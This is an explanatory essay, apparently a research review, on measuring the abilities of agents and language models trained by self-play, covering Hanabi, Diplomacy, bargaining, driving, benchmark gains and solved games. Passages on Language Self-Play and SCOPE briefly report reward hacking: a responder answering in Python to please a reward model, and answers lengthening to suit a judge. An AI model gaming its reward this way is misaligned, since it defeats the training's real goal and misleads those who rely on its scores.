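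Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how much such codes matter. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the random starting parameters and some network details. They then paired agents that had trained separately, which they call *cross-play*.

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
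| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All of these together | 24.06 | 22.07 |

With their own partners, the four groups scored within 0.2 points of each other. In cross-play, ordinary self-play agents scored almost nothing, although both partners were trained with the same method and each could play very well with a copy of itself.

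Other-Play is a version of self-play that discourages private codes. Before each training game, it shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player, so "blue" to one may be "red" to the other. The aim is to maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all shuffles φ, where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies and J is their expected score together. A code that depends on a particular colour fails in training, so the players stop using it.

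The researchers illustrate the idea with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play that maximises its own score settles on one of the nine, never the tenth, but separate runs settle on different ones. Strangers who each pick among the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. If both pull the tenth lever, they score 0.9 every time.

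Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a leading self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot, and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the first and 85% with the second. On the same decks, the Other-Play bot did better 15 times, did worse 3 times and tied twice.

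Whether the games with human partners missed an ability depends on which ability we want to measure. The self-play bot scored 9.15 with people and 23.99 with itself, so the lower score seriously underestimates how well it can play Hanabi with a partner who understands it. But that score is a fair measure of how well it cooperates with strangers. Most ordinary self-play agents also failed in cross-play with other machines, so we can't just blame the human players for the low score. However, each person played only one game with each bot, so we don't know how well they might have done together after some practice.

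Machine partners aren't a full substitute for people either. The self-play bot that people played with, one of the better ones, scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting parameters, but only 9.15 with humans. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) addresses this problem by examining how well coordination methods withstand changes in implementation details. Other-Play also requires someone to specify which features of the game are interchangeable, such as the colours. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports competitive results without that information, including with a bot meant to play like a human.

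### Seven players and no single ranking

The full game of Diplomacy has seven players and mixes cooperation with competition. A player who attacks a region often needs a neighbour's support, which counts only if the support order matches the attack exactly. Several ways of coordinating may work equally well, as long as all players use the same one.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained a seven-player version of DORA from scratch and tested it in games where one agent faces six copies of another. They compared it with SearchBot, an earlier program based on human games, and with a new agent trained first on human games and then by self-play. Scores depend on how much of the map each player controls at the end, and equally good players would average 1/7, or 14.3%.

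| Lone player | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA scored below its fair share among SearchBots, but SearchBot did much worse among DORAs. DORA and the human-started agent each scored very poorly when the other filled the remaining six seats, so it makes little sense to ask which of these two is stronger.

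An examiner who tested DORA only among SearchBots would conclude that it was slightly below average. That conclusion would miss a real ability of the group, which is how effectively six DORAs keep a different player from scoring. It is probably right about what one DORA can do among players with human habits, although these opponents were programs trained on human games and no people took part. DORA did better among six copies of DipNet, a weaker program based on human games, where it scored 22.8%, but SearchBot scored 49.4% in DORA's place.

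The human origin of the opponents can't explain all of this. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA a second time from a different random start, each version scored only 3% to 8% against six copies of the other. The two versions seem to have learned different conventions, neither of them human. The researchers conclude that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman play in this game. A follow-up, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), describes a training method that keeps the agent close to human play.

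### Language models that bargain with people

Systems that start from human language already share a convention with their human partners. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) used a bargaining game to test whether that is enough in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. Two players divide a few books, hats and balls, which are worth different amounts to each player. They chat, then each submits a private proposal, and both get nothing if the proposals are incompatible.

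If X and Y are the values that the two players receive, the first player's reward is X + λY. Players are rewarded only for their own share when λ = 0, play as a team when λ = 1, and gain only at each other's expense when λ = −1. The researchers had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself, trained it on the conversations that scored above average, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. They also had 60 crowdworkers play with models from different rounds.

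| Version of the game | Score with itself, before and after | Score with people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Own share only (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Team (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |

Most of the improvement carried over to people, in contrast to Hanabi. Games with people therefore revealed an ability that the model had acquired in self-play, though perhaps not a very deep one, since it had mainly learned to follow the rules and reach valid agreements. When players cared only about their own share, agreements with people rose from 13.3% to 76.5% of games. Among the games that ended in agreement, scores improved over the rounds of training when the model played itself (a correlation of 0.34) but not when it played with people (−0.04). Self-play results alone would have suggested that the model was learning to strike better bargains.

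The team version also shows hints of the Hanabi problem. Scores with people peaked at 11.6 and fell before the tenth round. By the tenth round, 64% of team games with people ended in agreement, compared with 91% of games between two copies of the model. Even a perfect division averages about 15 points, so the average score with people can't have been much above 9.6 (0.64 × 15). Some of the failures were human errors, because the model's messages had become long and people didn't always read them to the end. Scores with human partners may therefore miss some of what the model can do, but a good partner would also write messages that people finish.

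In the strictly competitive version, the trained models routinely failed to reach agreements with people. This was the most surprising result, because in theory self-play is well suited to exactly this kind of game. The models also showed no improvement in 100 games per round against GPT-4, a stronger model, so whatever they had learned probably worked only against themselves.

### Driving among recorded humans

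Driving combines personal goals with shared conventions, such as who gives way. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated drivers by self-play for the equivalent of about 63 years. The only rewards were +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. In a second version, the researchers trained a small network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, then penalised the self-play driver for straying too far from that network's behaviour.

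They tested both drivers on 10,000 new nine-second scenes from real traffic. In the first test, copies of the same driver controlled every vehicle. In the second, all other road users repeated their recorded movements. The pure self-play driver had a collision in 1.0% of drives in the first test, compared with 0.2% for the version with human data. In the second test, it caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes, compared with 0.7% for the other version. The two still completed almost the same share of drives in the second test without colliding or leaving the road, 96.7% and 96.8%, because the version with human data left the road more often.

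The driving agent trained purely by self-play finished a scene in 38 time steps on average, while the version trained with human data took 64, kept larger gaps and gave way at junctions. Driving through narrow gaps may be safer when every other driver does it too, but the pure self-play agent arguably lacked at least part of the ability to drive among people.

But the recorded humans are a fixed opponent, with the same drawback as the air hockey baseline. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained drivers against the recordings. These drivers caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with recorded humans, fewer than any of the self-play drivers, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves. Ranking drivers only by their collision rate with recorded humans would favour drivers trained among vehicles that never react.

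A recorded driver can't brake in response to a car cutting in, as a real driver could, so the test may exaggerate the danger of an assertive driver. The researchers partly checked this on the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, using simple rule-based drivers that adjust their speed to the vehicle ahead. Pure self-play caused collisions in 4.9% of runs with recorded humans and 3.8% with the reactive drivers. For the version with 30 minutes of human data, the figures were 2.6% and 2.8%. The gap between the two versions shrinks from 2.3 percentage points to 1.0, which is small enough to be chance. Some of the apparent inability to drive among humans may therefore be due to the recordings' inability to react, but measuring how much would require a test with people who can respond.

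## Language models trained by self-play and scored on human benchmarks

Liao, Tomlin and Klein tested their bargaining models at the game the models had practised. Most researchers who train language models by self-play instead report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, usually exam or competition problems written by people. They do this because few people need a language model that plays games such as tic-tac-toe. But the training then has little in common with the test, so a higher score needs careful interpretation.

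### Learning from small games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a simple trading game and Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with a three-card deck. One model plays both sides. On each turn it writes some reasoning and then its move. After the game, the winning side gets a reward of +1 and the losing side gets −1, and nobody grades the reasoning.

Training makes the model more likely to write whatever preceded a good result. Because going first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, the researchers keep a running average *b* of the results for each game and each side, and the model learns from the difference

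A = R − b

where R is the result of the game. If the first player has been averaging +0.4, a win counts as +0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its benchmark scores fell too.

Liu and colleagues used eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general academic knowledge. The table gives the average scores in percent. A "base" model has mainly learned to continue text. The last two models in the table had already been trained further to follow instructions or solve problems. For comparison, the researchers trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

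| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play gave every model a higher average than imitation did, though the Llama model did better after imitation on two of the mathematics benchmarks.

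### Inventing problems to solve

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a language model that proposes its own coding problems and solves them. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out whichever of these is missing. Running the code shows whether the answer is right. The model is rewarded for solving problems and for proposing ones that it solves only some of the time.

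The developers tested the model on existing coding and mathematics benchmarks and reported that it did better than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-made examples. The *Absolute Zero* abstract also suggests that an AI that surpassed human intelligence might learn little from tasks provided by people. Such tasks might also be of little use for measuring that AI's abilities, but the developers still used them to test their model.

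Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *R-Zero*, train two models that start as copies of each other. The Challenger earns a reward for setting problems at the edge of what the Solver can do, and the Solver earns one for solving them. Because the problems are mathematical and there is no program to run, the method treats the Solver's most common answer over several attempts as correct. Huang and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning.

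Like an answer key made of human moves, a majority vote can mark a correct answer wrong. Suppose the Solver answers 12 in four attempts out of ten, 15 in three, and a different number in each of the other three. If 15 is correct, the three correct attempts get no reward, and training makes the wrong answer more likely. The method depends on the Solver giving the correct answer more often than any single wrong answer.

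### Setting and answering instructions

Many requests, such as "explain how a Montessori classroom works", have no single correct answer. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one model alternate between writing instructions and following them. A second network, called a reward model, scored how good each response was, and the instruction writer earned more when the responses scored badly. Reward models generally learn from people's preferences, so human judgement shapes the training before the model is tested on any benchmark.

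Kuba and colleagues found that the game could degenerate. With one reward model, the responder learned to answer most requests in Python, which evidently scored well whether or not it helped. They therefore added a second score, the original model's rating of each exchange on a seven-point checklist.

They tested the result on AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions, with GPT-4o judging each response against one from the original model. Self-play with the checklist won 40.6% of comparisons, and ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions, won 40.9%. Kuba and colleagues count both as improvements, because they assume that the original model would win, tie and lose against itself equally often, which puts the break-even point at 33.3%. But a model has improved only if it wins more often than it loses. With 40.6% wins, that requires ties in more than 18.8% of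 comparisons, so the win rate alone can't settle the matter. (The abstract of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* on the ICLR conference website also mentions experiments in mathematics and coding.)

In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) replaced the reward model with a frozen copy of the model they were training. The Challenger reads a Wikipedia article and sets a task based on it. The frozen copy, which is also given the article, writes a list of criteria for a good answer. The Solver has to find the information by searching, and its reward depends mainly on the share of criteria it meets. The Challenger's reward is highest when the Solver meets half the criteria on average.

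This game also needed safeguards. Without them, the Challenger wrote generic tasks that had nothing to do with the article, and the Solver's answers grew longer and longer because the frozen copy tended to prefer long ones. With the safeguards in place, average scores on eight benchmarks of open-ended tasks rose as follows:

| Model | Before | After training on about 9,000 selected prompts | After self-play |
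|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

The models also improved by 7.8 to 13.8 points on short factual questions, which they had not practised. Kwan and colleagues call the method "data-free" because nobody supplies the tasks, but people wrote the articles. People also chose the four types of task the Challenger could set: long answers, summaries, plans and creative writing. These closely resemble what the benchmarks test, so the training had little chance to produce an ability that the benchmarks would miss.

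### Similar benchmark scores, different players

In *SPIRAL*, the training tasks differ much more from the tests. Liu and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker alone, and it averaged 43.4% on the eight benchmarks, about a point below the version trained on all three games. At tic-tac-toe against Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash, the poker-only model won 31.0% of games and the three-game model won 54.3%. Someone who saw only the benchmark averages would think the two models had nearly the same abilities.

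The benchmarks usefully measure how much of what a model learns in a game carries over to problems people care about. To look for signs of this transfer, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values, weighing each outcome by its probability, in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. Competition problems probably rarely require such calculations, so if the model became much better at weighing gambles, its mathematics scores would reflect only a small part of the improvement.

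A flat benchmark score may therefore mean that the model learned nothing from self-play, or that it learned something the questions don't require. DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B gained only 1.4 points on average, and on one competition, AMC-23, it scored 89.3% both before and after self-play. It may have had little left to learn that would help with mathematics, but it could still have become a much better poker player. Its win rates before and after training would help distinguish the two explanations. The GameSmith study scored models on both benchmarks and unseen game variants.

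### Learning how to answer

Self-play can also raise a model's benchmark score by teaching it to finish its reasoning and state a clear answer, even if it can't solve any more problems than before. Base models often ramble, or fail to put the answer in the place the grading program checks.

The game results suggest that the base model in *SPIRAL* had this sort of trouble. It won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, while a player that moved at random won 24.5%. At Pig Dice, where players keep rolling a die and decide when to stop, the base model won 0.2% of games and the trained model won 99.8%. Because the game depends partly on luck, differences in skill alone should not produce results this extreme. The most likely explanation is that the base model kept losing by giving invalid responses, and that Gemini also had some serious problem with the game.

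The benchmark results partly fit this explanation. The three base models gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points, while the two models with further training gained 2.0 and 1.4, though those two may also have had less left to learn. But a model that imitates games also gets plenty of practice at giving answers in the required format, and imitation raised Qwen3-4B-Base by only 5.7 points, compared with 10.5 for self-play. On the science and general-knowledge benchmarks, self-play still produced gains of 9.5 and 11.3 points, even though the researchers had shown the base model some worked examples, which should have helped it with the format. So format probably explains some of the improvement but not all. Counting the answers the grading program couldn't read before and after training would give a better estimate of how much.

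### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that some models improve even when the reward contains no information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and assigned rewards at random. The model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards depended on correct answers. They attribute the gain to training strengthening a useful habit the model already had, such as working through a problem in the style of computer code. Llama models, which lack this habit, did not benefit in the same way.

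Many of the self-play experiments use Qwen models. If random rewards can raise a Qwen model's score, a higher score after playing poker is weak evidence that the model learned anything from poker.

Liu and colleagues reply with two comparisons. When they trained a model against an opponent that moved at random, which they consider similar to a random reward, its performance collapsed. Training against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, helped, but less than self-play did. The choice of opponent evidently matters, which it shouldn't if any reward would work. However, a model playing a random opponent can still get more reward by playing better, which it couldn't do if the reward were random. A closer control would keep the self-play games but decide each winner by coin toss.

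Among other model families, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2.0 points from self-play. Octothinker-8B-Base, also based on Llama, gained 8.0, but its developers had given it extra mathematical training to make it respond to reinforcement learning more like Qwen. The gains Kwan and colleagues found in OLMo-3-7B are perhaps better evidence that self-play can help families other than Qwen, though those gains were on different tasks.

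### Sharpening what the base model could do

Even a gain that depends on the right rewards may not be a new ability. Yue and colleagues (2025) made this argument about reinforcement learning with checkable answers in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

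pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already find, and sometimes makes other correct answers harder for it to find.

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 60% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, training raises the average score from 6% to 30%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both at least once, for an average score of 99.7%, while the trained model can't score more than 50%.

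One reply is that many attempts leave a lot of room for luck. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition in several of these benchmark suites, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. A related objection is that the standard becomes far too generous as *k* grows. A chess player who chooses moves at random will eventually solve any puzzle. But nobody would say that training this player to grandmaster strength only sharpened an existing ability, because turning a 2% chance into a reliable skill is most of what people mean by learning.

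*ProRL* (2025), an empirical reply from researchers at Nvidia, reported that a model trained for much longer than usual solved some problems the base model never solved, however many attempts it had. The two results are compatible, since short training may mostly make a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, and longer training may teach it to solve new ones.

Pass@k doesn't measure abilities that the benchmark leaves out, because it uses the same human-written problems as the ordinary score. Researchers could also apply it to games, by measuring how often the base model would have found the trained model's moves.

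### A library with new names

Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test, *SE-BENCH*, that rules out sharpening, because an untrained model has no realistic chance of success. They took 268 functions from NumPy, a popular Python library for numerical computing, and gave them nonsense names in a new package called zwc. The function that calculates an average, for example, became zwc.kocito. They also put the data in a new kind of array, so that models couldn't use familiar shortcuts to avoid the new names, and had an AI model rewrite the documentation to match.

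The tasks are simple programming problems that an AI model wrote for the original NumPy. Yuan and colleagues kept only those that three other models all solved. A model can read the documentation during training but not during the test. Without any training, Qwen3-8B solved none of the tasks in 64 attempts each. With the documentation, it solved 85.3% of the tasks that need one function and 70.5% of those that need several, again within 64 attempts each. A model that passes the test without documentation must therefore have learned the new names.

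The researchers compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce correct solutions. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Tasks with one function | Tasks with several |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on prepared tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own tasks | 22.5% | 8.7% |
| Fine-tuning on prepared tasks | 39.6% | 11.6% |
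| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 54.4% | 17.9% |

In the successful fine-tuning runs, the model wrote its solutions with access to the documentation, then trained on them with the documentation removed. When the researchers left the documentation in during training, the model scored 0% on the test, apparently because it had learned to look up the names instead of remembering them.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that Absolute Zero failed because of two features of its learning method, and that models can teach themselves from tasks they invent. Standard reinforcement learning limits how much one update can change the probability of a piece of text. If the limit is 20%, a common setting, a name with a probability of one in a million needs about 76 updates in the same direction to become likely. It also reduces the probability of below-average answers, which may erase a name the model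 has only begun to learn. A version of reinforcement learning without either feature reached 51.0% on the tasks with one function, and restoring either one reduced this to zero.

The comparison between the two self-taught models is imperfect because Absolute Zero keeps changing the tasks it generates, while the fine-tuned model learned from tasks the original model had written. But reinforcement learning also failed on the prepared tasks, so the conclusion is probably right.

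Absolute Zero's score correctly shows that it hadn't learned the names, but not whether it had learned anything else. Neither a person nor a model can guess that "kocito" means "average" by becoming a better programmer. In this respect, SE-Bench is almost the opposite of Go, where everything a player needs to know follows from the rules. People also designed the functions behind the names, so the test would not reveal a useful operation that nobody had thought of.

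### Learning to predict without any human text

All the models described so far were trained on an enormous amount of human writing before self-play began. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts from random parameters instead. One network, the generator, writes short programs in a minimal programming language. When run, each program outputs a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). A second network, the learner, learns to predict each byte from the ones before it. This language can express any pattern that a computer can produce, so the generator can in principle create almost any prediction exercise.

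The generator's reward can't simply depend on how difficult its sequences are, because it could then print random bytes, which are impossible to predict and teach nothing. Cowsik and colleagues use

r = |**g** · P(θ_past − θ_now)|

**g** describes how small changes in the learner's parameters would affect its error on the sequence. θ_past − θ_now shows how the parameters have changed over the second half of training so far, and P adjusts for the size of the learning steps. **g** is close to zero if the learner has mastered the sequence, and should be largely unrelated to the direction of recent parameter changes if the sequence is noise. The generator's reward is therefore highest for sequences that extend what the learner has recently been learning.

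By round 512, the generator had written programs that produce Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. The researchers found none of these among 164 million programs written at random, which is as many new programs as the generator would write in more than 53,000 rounds.

This comes close to learning from rules alone, but it uses human knowledge in two small ways. The language includes ten shortcuts for patterns common in human-written programs. The researchers also chose training settings, such as the learning rate, by checking which gave the lowest error on web text and DNA.

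### The scaling result

Cowsik and colleagues tested the learner on data it had never seen, including text, images, music, speech, code and DNA. They measured its loss in bits per byte, where guessing blindly costs 8 bits and perfect prediction costs 0. As they spent more computing power C on self-play, the loss followed the curve

L(C) = E + A·C^(−b)

where E is the level at which the curve flattens out and *b* determines how quickly it gets there. For web text, *b* is 0.123, so ten times as much computing power removes about a quarter of the loss above E. The table compares these exponents with published ones for models trained directly on each kind of data.

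| Data | Self-play | Training on the data itself |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Small colour images | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| 8-bit audio | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

The loss falls remarkably regularly, given that neither network trains on any of this data. But similar exponents don't mean similarly accurate predictions. A learner with one million parameters, the size the researchers used to compare reward schemes, picked up only a little about text. It needed 5.34 bits per byte on web text, while good language models need roughly one. Random guessing would need about 6.6 if text used only the 95 characters on an English keyboard.

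The exponents may not be very reliable. When the researchers stored the same images with the colours in a different order, the exponent was 0.066 instead of 0.145, although they report no appreciable effect on prediction. The largest model had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the curves continue at the size of modern language models.

To explain the pattern, Cowsik and colleagues divide what a model can learn into *contingent information*, such as English vocabulary, and *universal structure*, such as repetition and nesting, which occurs in many kinds of data. They write the loss as

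L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

where N is the size of the model, D_c the amount of contingent information it has received and D_u the amount of universal structure. The capital letters A, B and C are constants here. Self-play increases only D_u, so the contingent term never shrinks and the loss levels off higher than it would with real data. The division is a proposal that fits the results, and the researchers haven't measured either quantity directly.

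### What natural data leaves out

Loss on natural data such as DNA is a broader measure than an exam, since people neither wrote the data nor grade the answers. But it still reflects only how well the model predicts patterns in the data the evaluators chose. If the model became very good at predicting a kind of sequence that occurs in none of these datasets, its score would stay the same.

The choice of test data also affects which method looks better. The researchers trained other models on sequences from artificial grammars, which have nested structures like those of language. These models predicted text and code better than the self-play models, but images, music and speech much worse.

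Tuning the settings on natural data adds a further bias, because it favours training runs in which the learner gains abilities that transfer to text and DNA. If the learner had gained an unfamiliar ability that helped less with text, the settings would have looked like a bad choice. Silver and Sutton's objection to human prejudgement applies here in a mild form, since the choice of measure influences which abilities develop as well as which ones get noticed.

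Cowsik and colleagues also gave the learner six tasks that don't use natural data, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers. The learner had to infer the rule from a series of worked examples, with no further training. With enough examples, it reversed strings, looked up stored pairs and tracked a stack of items almost perfectly. On the addition task, it first guessed the most common bytes, then after a few examples started copying earlier ones. After about four examples, it began to get the low-order binary digits of the sum right, and by about eight it began to get the rest. A computer can check every answer, though people still chose the six tasks.

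## Answers computed or checked from the rules

For a few games, a computer can work out the right answer in every position. It can't do this for larger games or mathematics, but it can sometimes show that a system's answers contradict each other, or confirm that a proof is valid. None of these methods requires a person to judge the answers.

### How a computer builds a tablebase

An endgame tablebase lists every chess position with a particular small set of pieces, such as king and queen against king and rook. It gives the result of each position when both sides play perfectly, and often the number of moves to checkmate. A computer builds the table backwards from finished games:

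1. It lists all the legal positions and marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. It marks a position as won if the player to move has at least one move that leaves the opponent in a lost position.
3. It marks a position as lost if every legal move leaves the opponent in a won position.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The positions still unmarked are draws.

Captures and promotions lead to different sets of pieces, so the computer has to build the tables for those sets first.

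A game of chess starts with 32 pieces, and each extra piece can multiply the number of positions by about 60. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) puts the storage for seven-piece tablebases at more than a hundred terabytes. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man later completed the first free seven-piece tablebase, which revoof announced on Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

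### Leela against perfect play

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to check Leela's moves in nine endings with three or four pieces. They tested every position in which a wrong move would change the result, more than 20 million in all. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a position could have several correct moves.

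The researchers compared two networks from the same self-play training run. The weak one had received only 60 updates since starting from random play and had a self-play rating of 1717. The strong one was rated 3062. These are their total mistakes:

| Network | Without search | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,062,448 (10.0%) | 171,949 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,586 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

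With search, the strong network made about one mistake in 29,000 positions, and none in the three-piece endings. The answer key evidently detects an ability that Leela learned through self-play, and it still separates players that are close to perfect because the test has so many positions.

More search usually helped, but not in every position. In one, the network alone chose a winning pawn move, while a search of 1,600 simulations chose a king move that only draws. The search settled on the pawn move after about 2,700 simulations.

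Marking single moves can miss a player's failure to make progress. A player could keep a won position won on every move without getting any closer to checkmate, until the game was drawn under the 50-move rule, which allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. Haque and colleagues left this problem for later work. Playing each position out against the tablebase would reveal it.

Endings also become harder as the number of pieces grows. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) tested a later version of Leela on a different selection of endings, sampling 1% of the five-piece positions. They found that the network without search erred in 0.13% of positions with three pieces, 0.88% with four and 1.7% with five. The endings differ in other ways too, so the increase may not be due to the number of pieces alone. But in *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller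 (2025) report that some five-piece endings are far too hard for even the strongest Leela network with a deep search. A nearly perfect score on four-piece endings is therefore poor evidence of how well a network plays positions with twenty pieces.

### Human puzzles with a computed key

In their own study, Husna and Müller tested the Go program KataGo on 22 endgame puzzles from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each puzzle, White wins by half a point with perfect play. Safe stones divide the board into small areas that don't affect one another, so an exact solver can analyse each area separately and combine the results.

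Averaged over five runs, KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58.2% of the puzzles without search and in 73.6% with a search of 100 positions. Larger searches raised the success rate at first and then lowered it. In one puzzle, KataGo still hadn't found the only winning move after examining more than 200,000 positions. It did better in games against the solver that started from positions further along in the puzzles' solutions, many of which were easier. It kept the win in 90.8% of those games.

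Here people chose the puzzles and a computer supplied the answers. The choice of puzzles exposed a weakness rather than hiding an ability. That weakness would be hard to see in ordinary games, where a half-point mistake rarely stands out. KataGo didn't learn from the rules alone, because it has some Go-specific inputs, but those inputs should have made the puzzles easier.

A computed key can also show that a program is weaker than people believed. Husna and Müller cite a study by John Romein and Henri Bal, who solved the African board game awari and then found that two top programs, previously thought almost perfect, played a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

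### What it means to solve a game

Connect Four is also a solved game. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid of seven columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. In 1988, James Allen and Victor Allis independently showed that the first player can always win.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, explain that a *weakly* solved game has a known winning strategy from the starting position, while a *strongly* solved game has a known best move in every position that can arise. A test that asks about arbitrary positions needs a strong solution as its answer key. Zhou and Riis similarly distinguish a "champion", which gets the best possible result from the start of the game, perhaps by steering towards positions it knows, from an "expert", which plays correctly in any position.

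*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) reports a network that scored 99.28% on a reduced Connect Four board, with 751 positions handled as exceptions. But the network's weights were programmed directly, so the score doesn't show what self-play can learn.

### Nim and its formula

Nim has an answer key that works for boards of any size. Players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

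To find the best move, write the heap sizes in binary and count the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move loses against perfect play. Suppose the heaps are 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

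Three columns are odd, so the player to move can win. The only winning move is to take 7 from the heap of 9. That leaves 2, which is 0010 in binary, and makes every column even. Any move the opponent makes next will make at least one column odd, and the first player can then make them all even again. This continues until the first player takes the last counter.

Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on boards with five, six and seven heaps. In the position above, the five-heap program's network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking 8 counters, which loses. Only about nine of 4.2 million simulations tried the winning move. But the whole five-heap game has just 3,840 positions, so working backwards, as with a tablebase, would solve it almost instantly.

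On the seven-heap board, the network's top-ranked move was correct hardly more often than a random one. The program also failed to find any of the three winning opening moves after more than 4 million simulations. Its Elo rating had still risen for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off, but that rating was based only on games against its own earlier versions. Checking its moves against the formula showed that it had barely learned to find winning moves.

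Even an exact answer key can produce a misleading percentage. Zhou and Riis report that the five-heap program's value network told winning positions from losing ones about 90% of the time, compared with just over 60% for six heaps and about 50% for seven. They treat 50% as the score for guessing. But only 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions are losing, so a network that labeled every position a win would also score 90%. On seven heaps it would score about 94%, unless the test sample was balanced. The seven-heap network still hadn't learned to judge positions, since it rated the position after every opening move as close to even.

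Zhou and Riis blame the difficulty of learning *parity*, whether a number is odd or even. We can still make a reasonable guess about who is ahead in Go when one corner of the board is covered, but when one heap in Nim is covered, we may not be able to learn anything from the other heaps about whether the columns are even. Two further experiments support this explanation. When they replaced the five-heap network with a table that stored each position separately, the program's move accuracy roughly doubled. When they assigned each heap to one of the players, which makes parity irrelevant, the network learned the best strategy within ten rounds.

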